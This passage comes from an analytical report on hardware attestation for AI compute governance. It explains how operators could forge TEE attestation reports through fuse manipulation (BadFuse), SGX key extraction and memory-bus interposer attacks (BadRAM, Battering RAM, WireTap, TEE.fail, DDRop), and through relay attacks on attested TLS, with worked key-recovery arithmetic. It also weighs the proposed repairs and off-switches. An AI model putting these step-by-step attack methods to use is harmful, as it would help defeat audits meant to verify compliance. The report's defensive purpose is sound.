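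Each restart answers one yes-or-no question about one bit, so a 256-bit seed takes 256 restarts. Guessing the whole seed at once could take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which no computer could ever finish. If a restart takes five minutes, which is an assumption, the attack takes

256 × 5 minutes = 1,280 minutes, or about 21 hours

The operator can automate this and run it on many servers at the same time.

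### What the seed allows and what the attack leaves behind

With the root seed, the operator can meet any minimum firmware version the auditor sets, and can even sign reports for firmware AMD has not released. The auditor could reject unreleased versions, but a sensible forger would claim the current one.

The bit-by-bit method does leave a permanent mark. It ends with every 0 in the seed turned into a 1, so the chip can no longer derive the endorsement key that AMD certified. The operator can still forge reports in the chip's name on another computer. But if an inspector started the server with official firmware from the inspector's own flash memory and asked for a report, the signature should not match AMD's certificate. This test is an inference from how the attack works, and Shen and Qin do not propose it.

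The same inspection might miss the method that replaces the key. A chip that trusts the attacker's key should reject AMD's official firmware, and that rejection would reveal the change. However, the fuse map includes fuses for revoking the replacement key. An attacker who blew these might make the chip trust AMD's key again, with the original seed intact.

The published attack works only on Milan, because it starts with MilanLaunchy. But the secure-processor flaw that AMD disclosed in August 2026 could let an attacker run code on Zen 4 and Zen 5. If the boot loader on those chips can blow the seed's fuses, an attack like BadFuse may work there too. AMD could settle this by stating which generations write-protect those fuses.

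### The proposed repairs and AMD's reply

Shen and Qin propose a separate write-protection control for the seed's fuses, so that nothing can change them after manufacture. They also want AMD to make the existing error checks mandatory. Milan has room for 160 check bits alongside the seed, plus a checksum, but AMD left these checks off. With the checks on, the boot ROM could correct a small change, so the endorsement key would stay the same and the attacker would learn nothing. After too many changes, it would stop the boot.

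To stop the other method, the researchers say SEV-SNP processors should not let anyone replace the root public key. Alternatively, AMD could include the public key when calculating the chip's secrets. Firmware signed by an attacker would then receive different secrets from firmware signed by AMD, even if both had the same version number.

AMD could go further and include a hash of the firmware itself, so that any altered firmware would get the wrong keys. Shen and Qin point out that the chip could then no longer sign reports for an older version than the one installed, and that AMD could no longer release several firmware builds under one security version number. An auditor would lose little without the first ability, but cloud companies may depend on both.

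These repairs are for new processors. Milan can be protected only if AMD built write protection into the chip and can still switch it on permanently. Even that would not help with seeds that owners have already extracted.

Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". AMD reasoned that the scenario is a chain of attacks and that the attacker first needs MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

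This reasoning is unsound because MilanLaunchy is still possible. AMD counts it as mitigated in 2021, but the fix only limited the stolen keys to an old version number, and BadFuse removes that limit. Being a chain attack does not make it any harder, since the operator controls the server at every step. An auditor who suspects the operator should not accept Milan reports at any firmware version, unless someone other than the operator has had custody of the chips since manufacture.

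### Intel's root keys

Intel has had a similar problem with its SGX keys. Each SGX processor has two root secrets in its fuses, a provisioning key and a sealing key. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* explains that the processor derives a certification key from both, and that Intel signs this key so outsiders can verify attestation reports. Anyone with both root secrets could derive the certification key and forge reports for that processor.

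In August 2024, a researcher from the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced that he had "extracted Intel SGX Fuse Key0, AKA Root Provisioning Key" and that the sealing key was "also compromised", according to the post quoted by Intel (2024). But Intel encrypts these secrets before storing them in the fuses. The security company Mithril Security argued in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that the keys were therefore useless to an attacker. It credited Intel's layered design and said users did not need to take any action.

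On 31 March 2026, the researcher reported that he had extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake processor. Intel describes this as the key that decrypts a processor's own SGX key. If both claims are correct, he now has everything he needs to forge reports for the processors whose fuses he has read. Intel calls the finding a "potential" disclosure.

Intel's announcements came without a full technical account of the SGX extraction, but Positive Technologies has described its attack on a related set of fuses. Its *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* concerns the fuses that hold the root keys of Intel's management engine, a small separate processor that runs security functions. Intel encrypts the contents of these fuses with a key that all chips of the same generation share. The researchers first obtained the encrypted contents by using the chip's own power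 controls, in a debugging mode, to disturb its voltage. They then had to find the shared key, which never leaves the chip's cryptographic hardware.

They could not read the key but could overwrite it one byte at a time. A byte has 256 possible values. The attacker encrypts a known message with the real key, then replaces one byte with each possible value until the result matches. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes, so this takes at most

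256 × 16 = 4,096 attempts

Trying every possible key could take 2¹²⁸ attempts. The weakness is the same as in BadFuse: the designers prevented software from reading a secret but allowed it to overwrite part of it and observe the result. A reviewer should therefore check who can write to a secret as carefully as who can read it.

The shared key made the damage worse because Positive Technologies needed to extract it only once for each generation. The company published the keys for two generations, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, and says Intel can correct the flaw only in new chips. Intel replied in *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025) that its analysis had not changed and that researchers had reported the underlying vulnerabilities between 2017 and 2021.

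Intel argues more convincingly that the SGX problem affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, which are inexpensive Pentium and Celeron processors, and does not affect TDX. A data centre auditor is unlikely to encounter these chips. Intel also says the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked its latest fixes and the recommended flash protection. That should reassure someone with a well-maintained laptop but not an auditor, because an operator that wants to forge reports can leave its own machine unprotected.

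The blog Unmitigated Risk calls the SGX extraction unpatchable because the keys are in fuses. Intel cannot give the affected chips new root keys, but it can change how verifiers treat reports from those chips. So far, Intel says it has made "informational changes" to its attestation service for one of the platforms, pointing to a security advisory. An auditor that wants to exclude these processors should do so in its own policy.

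### The costs of a change that nobody can undo

A minimum-version fuse also prevents harmless rollbacks. Administrators sometimes go back to older firmware because an update crashes a server. Once the fuse blocks the old version, they have to wait for the manufacturer to fix the new one. If someone mistakenly sets the minimum above the newest available version, the server won't start. A manufacturer should therefore test an update widely before raising the minimum, but an attacker can still use the old version during that time.

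A server maker can use fuses in an AMD processor to lock it to the maker's own firmware. The processor still works, but it will not run on another maker's board. The trade publication ServeTheHome expected this to create more electronic waste and confusion in the used-server market. Dell, which uses these locks, told the publication that the feature was good for the environment. HPE uses a different method, and told ServeTheHome (2020) that it does not "burn, fuse, or permanently store" its public key in AMD processors.

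Whoever blows the fuses can make mistakes or cheat. AMD ships its processors with the vendor lock off, and Shen and Qin report that most motherboard makers never configure it. Intel's complaint about missing flash protection also concerns a step computer makers should finish before selling a machine. For an AI rule, the operator is the worst party to blow the fuses because it gains from leaving the protection off. A regulator could have the manufacturer blow the fuses before delivery and test a sample of chips on arrival.

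The manufacturer also needs watching, at least under a treaty. Intel says it removes all traces of each SGX sealing key from its systems after burning the key into the fuses, but heise online reports that Intel keeps a copy of the provisioning key in secure hardware. Positive Technologies describes an Intel debugging module that could read the management engine's root secrets on any machine where someone loads it. The researchers call the module a "real backdoor", though they have never seen it. A country that distrusts the manufacturer's government would want to inspect how the factory creates the secrets and which tools can read them afterwards.

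Write access to fuses is dangerous even without forgery. An attacker who can blow any fuse on a Milan processor might revoke its signing keys and leave the server unable to start. This is also an inference from the fuse map, but it is a reason to restrict write access to all fuses, including those that hold no secrets.

Fuses help with chips already sold only if those chips contain spare fuses and a circuit or permanent program that checks them. Otherwise the owner has to replace the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that replacing the chips used in frontier AI development would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturers begin.

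### Off-switches that do not depend on a report

A regulator could avoid some of that delay by putting a licence check in firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that existing AI chips could run modified firmware that needs occasional permission from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. Such a check depends on a minimum-version fuse, because without one an owner could reinstall the earlier firmware and use the chip without a licence. An owner who never installed the modified firmware could keep using the old version. The chip designer would have to sign the new firmware, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a well-timed voltage disturbance can make some chips accept firmware with no valid signature.

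Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes building the check into the silicon, using thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across each AI chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To get an allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature before raising its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

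Someone who wanted to use the chip without a licence would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. On an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion, 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5% of the transistors

The chip doesn't need an internet connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, and says that satellite links or storage devices could carry the messages if the network failed. The amount of data is manageable. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, and a typical signature of 64 bytes, one full set of licences would contain

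10,000 × 10,000 × 64 bytes = 6.4 gigabytes

That fits on a cheap memory stick. But the allowances reset to zero whenever the chips lose power, so after a power cut someone would have to collect new random numbers from every block and bring back new licences before work could resume.

Petrie's main design avoids the weakness behind BadFuse. The blocks contain only a public key, so they have no secret to extract. The key is part of the wiring, so nobody can overwrite it. Petrie prefers wiring to antifuses (one-time bits that a high voltage switches on) because someone could program antifuses wrongly after manufacture.

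Some of his alternative designs give up this advantage. He would add them in case someone breaks the public-key cryptography, and they store secrets in antifuses. In one, each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and each licence has to reveal 50 of them. After 100 licences, an attacker who recorded them all would know up to half of the bits. For a new request, they would still have to guess about 25:

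2²⁵ = 33,554,432 guesses

Trying them all would take about 388 days at one guess a second. But an owner who could write to the antifuses could set all 10,000 bits to 1, and would then know the whole secret without guessing or reading any of it. Petrie's table of attacks does not include this one. A chip with these blocks would need the write protection that Shen and Qin recommend for root seeds.

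Another option is to count licences with antifuses, so that the chip never accepts the same one twice. Petrie notes that the antifuses depend on a high-voltage supply that an attacker might disable. If that stopped the counter from advancing, the owner could keep reusing an old licence, so the block should confirm that the counter has advanced before it grants any allowance.

Thousands of blocks do not help if they all share the same design flaw, as all Milan boot ROMs did. Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip, which is sensible but gives auditors more circuits to review.

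The off-switch also shares the main drawback of fuses. If the authority loses its signing key, every chip that relies on the key will stop working permanently once its allowance runs out. If someone steals the key, they can license those chips forever. Petrie recommends storing backup copies in several places, requiring several parties to approve each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Fuses could be added to revoke a stolen key, but whoever could blow them might also be able to disable the chips.

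A licence on its own controls how much a chip can work but not which program it runs. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that a regulator might renew licences only after receiving evidence that the owner had followed the rules. If that evidence is an attestation report, an operator with a stolen root seed can forge it and receive a valid licence. Short licences would limit the damage, because the regulator could stop renewing them once it discovered the forgery.

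## Cheap physical attacks that fuses do not stop

A fuse can keep a secret inside the processor, but a server's working data is far too large to fit there. Most of it sits in memory modules, small boards that plug into slots on the motherboard. Anyone who opens the case can reach the memory bus, the wires between those slots and the processor. TEEs use access restrictions to stop hostile software and memory encryption to stop physical attacks, as Wilke (2025) explains in a doctoral thesis. Since late 2024, researchers with equipment costing from $10 to $1,000 have shown that the encryption does not stop physical attacks.

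Some of the data on those memory modules determines what an attestation report contains, and better fuses would not protect it. AMD keeps the launch record there, including the measurement. On Intel servers, the enclaves that handle the signing keys run on the main cores and also use ordinary memory.

### What the encryption leaves out

Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address, under the same key, always gives the same ciphertext. For example, if a program stores a setting at one address, the processor might encrypt "on" there as 9F2C and "off" as 41B7. Someone watching the memory bus can't decrypt either value, but once they work out that the program has stored "on", they can recognise every later "on" at that address. With enough observations, they can build a dictionary of ciphertexts without finding the key.

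The processor also has no way to check that the data it reads back is the latest it wrote. Cryptographers call this missing property freshness. If the setting in the example controls the monitor in the data centre, an attack could go like this:

| What happens | Ciphertext in memory | What the processor reads |
|---|---|---|
| The program starts with the monitor off | 41B7 | "Off" |
| The program switches the monitor on | 9F2C | "On" |
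| The operator puts the old ciphertext back | 41B7 | "Off" |

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, so nobody can tell an old entry from a new one.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for PCs, protected against replayed data and used non-deterministic encryption. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says that Intel gave up both protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

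### Two addresses for one memory cell

Each memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor at startup. BadRAM alters that chip. Suppose a module has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, but reports eight. The processor will use addresses 0 to 7, but the module has only two address wires, so it ignores the highest bit. Address 6 (110 in binary) then leads to the same cell as address 2 (010), making it an alias of address 2.

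An alias gets around AMD's page-ownership table. If the table blocks the host from writing to address 2, the host writes to address 6 instead, where no rule applies. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) used this against SEV-SNP. They copied an approved virtual machine's encrypted measurement over an unapproved one's, which the table exists to prevent, as Kowatek's *AMD's trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* describes. SecurityWeek puts the cost of the equipment at $10.

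The researchers could not do the same to Intel's TDX or the server version of SGX. *Rogue Memory* explains that both already had trusted firmware that searches for aliases at startup, and extra data in memory that marks which addresses are protected. AMD's reports now include a flag for a similar check, shown as "memory address check" in the sample report.

That flag describes only the last boot. Battering RAM, an attack from a team at KU Leuven, exploits this limitation. An interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, passes every signal through unchanged while the server starts, so the check finds no alias. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to The Hacker News (2025). An AMD server under this attack would still correctly report that its memory check had succeeded.

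The interposer cost under $50 and works with DDR4, the older of the two memory types in current servers. Keysight (2025) reports that the interposer let the researchers falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. On SGX, it let them read and write any enclave's memory in plaintext, because server SGX encrypts every enclave with the same key. An attacker can therefore have the processor encrypt chosen data in their own enclave and redirect the encrypted data into someone else's.

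### Reading a signing key through the encryption

WireTap, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published shortly after Battering RAM, changes nothing in memory. Its interposer only listens, and the attacker uses deterministic encryption to work out a signing key. The method depends on a property of ECDSA, the signature scheme Intel uses for attestation. Each ECDSA signature needs a new secret number, *k*. The signature has two public halves, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

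s = (h + r × d) ÷ k (mod n)

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key, and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number *n*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation:

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r (mod n)

With small invented numbers, n = 23, h = 4, r = 3, s = 6 and k = 7, this gives

d = (6 × 7 − 4) ÷ 3 = 38 ÷ 3 (mod 23)

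The remainder of 38 after division by 23 is 15, and 15 ÷ 3 = 5, so the private key is 5.

The attacker therefore only has to find *k*. Signing software works through *k* a few bits at a time and uses each group to pick an entry from a table of precomputed values. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit *k* needs 64 lookups. The attacker builds a dictionary of the 16 entries in encrypted form, then watches which ones the program uses. Each match reveals four bits of *k*. Programmers write such code to take the same time whatever *k* is, which prevents timing attacks but does not stop an attacker from matching encrypted entries.

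eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* explains that the WireTap attack recovered the key of Intel's Quoting Enclave, the program that signs SGX reports. Keysight puts the cost of the setup at about $1,000. Particle News, a news aggregator and so a weaker source, says the attack took about 45 minutes.

WireTap worked only on DDR4. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues at the same universities extended the method to DDR5, the faster memory in newer servers, and called the attack TEE.fail. Operators of TEE services had argued that physical attacks needed a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues trace an estimate of around $170,000 for a memory tap to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019). They built their own tap from second-hand equipment for under $1,000.

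The tap covers only one of the 16 memory channels in a TDX server, so Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system's kernel to send the data they wanted through that channel. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key of the enclave that certifies report-signing keys for both SGX and TDX. An attacker with this key can certify their own signing key and sign any report on a computer with no TEE. Chuang and colleagues also used the forged reports to get past Nvidia's GPU attestation. The Intel machines they attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so they had every fix Intel offered. An auditor can't exclude the forgeries by raising the minimum version, because no fixed version exists.

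AMD did better on this point because its endorsement key stays inside the secure processor. However, on a Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine. Zen 5's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but a board on the memory bus can still read it. The operator could not use the extracted keys to sign attestation reports, but if one of them secured the auditor's connection, the operator could impersonate the approved program while presenting a true report.

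### Writes that disappear

Until September 2026, interposers for DDR5 could only observe memory traffic, because the newer memory sends its commands in a way that makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. DDRop needs no redirection. Its interposer makes a write fail and suppresses the memory module's error signal, so the old data stays in place and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The old data still decrypts correctly, so only a freshness check would reveal the failed write.

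The attack exploits the way Intel's TDX module sets up a page table, which maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. The module clears a new table by writing empty entries to it. If DDRop drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker had left in that memory. The attacker's own virtual machine can then map its addresses to any location in the server's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step works every time.

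To forge a report, the operator starts an unapproved virtual machine, uses the corrupted page table to reach the machine's control record, and replaces the measurement with that of the approved image. The TDX module then issues a valid report with the false measurement. The operator can also turn on debugging in someone else's virtual machine. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working, as in the BREAKFAST attack on AMD.

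DDRop has a more limited effect on AMD, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues say it can interfere with protected virtual machines on SEV-SNP, but they claim forged attestation only for TDX. This doesn't show that AMD is safer overall, because BadRAM, Battering RAM and the software attacks on AMD's launch record all forged measurements on AMD.

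The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to alter protected data on an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading it. DDRop also runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail had to slow down the memory bus, which an alert administrator might notice.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Physical access | Software control | Effect on attestation |
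|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4 and DDR5 | About $10 | Altering a memory module | Hypervisor | False measurement on AMD SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Fitting an interposer | Host software | False measurement on AMD SEV-SNP, and full access to Intel SGX memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Fitting an interposer with a signal analyser | None modified, according to Particle News | Stolen signing key for Intel SGX |
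| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Fitting an interposer with a signal analyser | Operating system kernel | Stolen certification key for Intel SGX and TDX, and keys from inside AMD virtual machines |
| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | One brief visit | Hypervisor and boot firmware | False measurement on Intel TDX |

The cost in the table is for one set of equipment, and the attacks scale differently. TEE.fail needs one successful extraction per key, after which the operator can put the equipment away and forge that chip's reports anywhere. With DDRop, every server that is to give a false report needs its own interposer. For a building with 1,000 servers, the parts would cost

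1,000 × $159 = $159,000

That figure is less than the old estimate for tapping a single machine, but it excludes labour. An inspector can also find a thousand hidden circuit boards more easily than one stolen key.

### Disturbing the voltage and opening the chip

An owner also controls the processor's power supply. A brief, well-timed change in voltage, called a glitch, can make a circuit skip a step or get a comparison wrong. In 2021, Buhren and Krachenfels glitched the secure processors of Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips while the boot ROM was checking whether a public key was AMD's. The ROM then accepted firmware that they had signed themselves. A minimum-version fuse would probably not have helped, because whoever signs the firmware also chooses its version number.

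Fuses can store a minimum version inside the processor, but some computers keep counters in a separate flash chip, where an owner can attack them more easily. Researchers at Technische Universität Berlin demonstrated this on PCs, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*. They used a voltage glitch to extract the key that authenticates a Winbond flash chip's messages, then used an interposer to impersonate the chip and confirm counter increases that never took place.

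The counter in that case tracked wrong guesses at a disk-encryption PIN. On tested AMD machines whose flash had no rollback protection, the researchers could copy the flash contents while the counter was low and write them back later. Without a working limit, trying every six-digit PIN takes 20 days instead of the normal 19 years. A minimum firmware version stored in the same chip would have the same weakness, which is the freshness problem in a different kind of memory. An auditor told that a server has "rollback protection" should therefore ask whether the counter is inside the processor.

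The most laborious way to obtain a root seed is to open the chip and look at the fuses. Most high-performance chips are mounted face down, with bare silicon on top. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains that near-infrared light passes through silicon. An attacker can therefore remove the chip's lid, grind the silicon thinner and watch the transistors switch from behind, or cause errors with a laser. In September 2026, AMD disclosed that a researcher had used this kind of optical probing to recover part of the encrypted configuration of its older 7-series FPGAs, chips that customers can rewire with a data file. The researcher was observing working circuits, whereas reading a fuse may require an electron microscope and the removal of more material, which can destroy the chip.

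The microscopes that laboratories use to inspect faulty chips generally cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though some laboratories rent out time on them. Suppose the rate is $400 an hour and one chip takes 80 hours:

80 × $400 = $32,000 per chip

Both figures are assumptions, and a first attempt on an unfamiliar chip would cost far more. At these prices, a company could afford to do this to one processor, but a thousand would cost $32 million. On Intel chips the result might also be useless, since Intel encrypts the root keys before storing them in fuses. An operator who wants false reports has little reason to pay for any of this when a $159 circuit board is enough.

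### Whether "out of scope" is an answer

AMD and Intel do not dispute the results, but reply that they do not promise protection against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the work "does not change" the company's earlier statement on such attacks. Both companies took the same position on DDRop.

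The reply is somewhat persuasive for a tenant of a large cloud company, since the provider guards its buildings and has little to gain from an attack. But De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who might get a few minutes alone with a server, including a contractor with access to the racks, someone who handles the machine in transit, and an official with a legal order. KU Leuven (2025) adds that an attacker with physical access can use Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

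The vendors' reply is less convincing given how confidential computing is marketed. De Meulemeester and colleagues' BadRAM slides summarize the sales pitch as locking out the cloud provider, but the provider has more physical access than anyone. A tenant who accepts the reply trusts the provider's guards to prevent physical attacks and relies on the hardware only to stop remote intruders and dishonest administrators who can't reach the racks. Customers may think they bought more protection than this, though it is still worth paying for.

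The reply amounts to an admission that the product does not cover the case of an owner bound by an AI rule, because that owner already has all the physical access and software control listed in the table.

Several blockchain services already use a similar arrangement, letting strangers join a network with their own servers, wherever those are, as long as each server presents a valid attestation report. The machine's owner then has a reason to cheat. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, which uses TDX to keep pending Ethereum transactions private and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected.

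They also attacked Secret, a network for private contracts whose currency was worth about $57 million in total. All of its validating computers share one master key. The researchers could have used an Intel key they had already stolen to forge a report and obtain the master key, but they instead read a private key directly from an enclave on one computer. That gave them the master key and exposed every contract on the network. Better protection for the signing enclave would therefore not have prevented the attack, because an attacker on the bus can target the application's own secrets.

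An AI auditor has an advantage over these networks because it deals with a known company in a known building and can send inspectors. It should still assume the operator is at least as capable as the hobbyists Chuang and colleagues had in mind.

### Checking every read

Freshness checks would remove the weakness itself. The processor could detect altered data by storing a short cryptographic tag beside each block, but an attacker could still restore an old block along with its old tag, and the two would match. To catch this, the processor has to count its writes to each block and include the count in the tag.

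Those counters then need protection of their own. There are too many to keep on the chip, so a processor would store them in memory, guard them with a smaller set of counters, guard those with a smaller set again, and keep only the last one inside. In a simplified design with blocks of 64 bytes and counters of 8 bytes, one terabyte of memory (2⁴⁰ bytes) needs

2⁴⁰ ÷ 64 = 2³⁴ blocks, or about 17 billion

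2³⁴ × 8 bytes = 2³⁷ bytes, or one-eighth of the memory

Eight counters fit in a block, so each level is an eighth the size of the one below. The processor would need 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte, where a single read from memory could turn into 13 in the worst case. Processors can avoid most of the extra reads by keeping recently used counters on the chip, so the slowdown depends heavily on the program and would be worst for programs that jump around in large amounts of data.

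The approach works for small amounts of memory on PC processors with the older SGX, but Chuang and colleagues say that using it at server scale needs more research. It also requires new chips, because Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing ones. Programs could disguise their data before storing it, which would make a dictionary of ciphertexts useless, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that software countermeasures to TEE.fail are likely to be expensive.

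Intel already sells a partial version, an optional cryptographic integrity mode in which the processor adds tags but no counters. Intel recommends the mode against attacks that use aliases and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 models with performance cores. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would stop DDRop from tampering with other people's virtual machines, because those use different keys. It does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine, because the processor encrypts the record of that measurement with the same machine's key. The mode therefore helps a tenant who fears a dishonest host, but the operator in the data centre example could still forge its reports.

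### Looking for added hardware

Intel's startup check for memory aliases stopped BadRAM, which gives the memory module a false size before the server boots. Battering RAM then passed the same kind of check by behaving normally until the check was over.

The processor could repeat the search for aliases at random moments while the server runs. That would make an interposer riskier to use, though someone who controls the hypervisor may be able to tell when a check begins and switch the interposer off. The search would also miss DDRop, which creates no aliases. To detect DDRop, the processor would have to write test values and check whether they arrived, but the attack drops only the writes the attacker selects, so the test values could arrive intact. WireTap and TEE.fail do not change the data, so testing the memory's contents can't reveal them.

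Chip designers can make the bus harder to reach by putting the memory in the same package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer. Makers of AI GPUs already do this with their fastest memory. But the confidential virtual machine that controls the GPU runs on an ordinary server processor, which usually still has removable memory modules.

### Guarded sites

If the hardware can't resist someone with physical access, the auditor has to know who has had access. Intel points out that a platform's owner can identify its machines by their certificates, so a customer knows which company is responsible for protecting them. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects now check that a server is in a known cloud company's building, or accept reports only from a list of individual processors in secure places.

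These lists work because the cloud company has no stake in the blockchain. In the data centre example, the guards, cameras and locks belong to the party under suspicion, so the auditor would need its own. The protection also has to begin before the operator first touches the server, because an operator who extracts a key on the day of delivery can use it for years, however well the building is guarded afterwards. DDRop takes minutes to install, so even a short gap in the camera footage would matter.

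Independent custody is expensive and intrusive, but it is the only one of these protections that an auditor could add to servers already on sale. It would also cover unpublished attacks that require physical access. Software attacks such as Fabricked would still work from outside the guarded room.

### Enclosures that show or respond to tampering

A tamper-evident enclosure, such as a server case with a numbered seal across it, shows afterwards that someone has opened it. The seal is cheap, but it only helps once an inspector checks it and can tell the original from a good copy. If inspectors come every three months, a broken seal may mean the auditor can no longer trust the last three months of reports.

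A tamper-responding enclosure detects an intrusion with sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires, and the device immediately erases its keys or refuses to start. An operator who opened such a server to tap the memory bus would find the signing key erased. The enclosure needs power to do this, usually from a battery, and a false alarm can disable a working server.

For attestation, the enclosure has to surround the memory modules and the bus as well as the processor. Technicians routinely replace failed memory modules, and each repair would require someone the auditor trusts to open the enclosure and load new keys. The server's heat also has to escape through the enclosure's walls. The flexHEG proposal avoids some of these problems by enclosing each AI chip together with its guarantee processor.

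AMD is moving part of the protection into the chip. In November 2026 it announced Versal TR, a family of adaptive chips with a second piece of silicon bonded to the back. According to TechRadar, this piece detects physical attacks and prevents the chip from starting if someone tampers with it or removes it. It should make optical probing much harder. But it does not cover the wires to external memory, and AMD aims these chips at uses such as defence systems and data centre networking, not confidential virtual machines.

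AMD says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. It does not expect to supply samples until the second half of 2027, so independent researchers have not yet been able to attack the design. DDRop's circuit board, firmware and attack code are public, so regulators have a cheap way to test any enclosure that is said to protect a server's memory. They could give an independent team a sealed server, along with a few spares to practise on, and see whether the team can fit the board without losing the keys.

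## Genuine reports that vouch for the wrong machine or the wrong thing

If the operator's servers had flawless firmware and enclosures that nobody could open, nobody could steal a signing key or falsify a measurement, so every attestation report would be true. The operator could still mislead the auditor by answering from a different server, exploiting the approved program after launch, or hiding some machines. Better chips do little to prevent this. The auditor needs better connection protocols, a list of known chips, and checks that don't involve attestation.

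### Diversion and relay

The auditor reaches the servers over a network that the operator controls, so it has to establish which machine is answering as well as what software it is running. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, a website presents a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms the site's name. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this exchange, and some versions send the report instead of the certificate.

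Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined two designs in which the report replaces the certificate, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and found that neither verifies the server's identity. An attacker on the network can therefore divert a connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who has compromised one of those servers can divert everyone's connections to it.

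Sardar (2025) proposed keeping the ordinary certificate to prove the server's name and adding the report to show the state of its software. That protects a hospital whose connection an outsider might divert. It does little for the auditor, because the operator owns the servers' names. The operator can copy server 3's certificate onto its one compliant server, which will pass both checks.

In a relay attack, the client accepts a report from one machine but is connected to another. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes an attacker who takes over an application and forwards the attestation request to a different machine that has the approved software. The client could then be talking to any program, whereas in a diversion attack the auditor at least talks to an approved one.

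### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

The usual defence against relays is to put a value specific to the connection into the caller's data field of the report. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven such values in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for message sequences that break a stated security property. All seven allowed relay attacks. The table combines their list with the one in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026).

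| What the caller's data contains | Who has used it |
|---|---|
| The random number that the client sends in every TLS connection | Meta, in its first design |
| A fresh random number sent for attestation | None listed |
| A value computed from the client's first message | None listed |
| The server's public key | None listed |
| The attestation number and the computed value | None listed in September |
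| The attestation number and the server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, an industry proof of concept, and Meta's revised design |
| All three of the last items | An early IETF draft |

Random numbers fail because the operator can forward them to the compliant server. Including the server's public key in the report stops this unless someone outside the virtual machine has the matching private key. Companies often load one private key onto many servers so that any of them can answer for the same website. A data centre operator that did this would have the key and could attach the compliant server's report to a connection that ends at an unapproved server. The auditor should therefore approve only images that generate the key inside the virtual machine and never export it.

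Even that may not be enough. Sardar and colleagues point out that the chip signs the caller's data with no information about how the virtual machine generated its key or whether anyone else has a copy. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. An attacker might be able to guess a key made from such numbers, and the report would still look normal.

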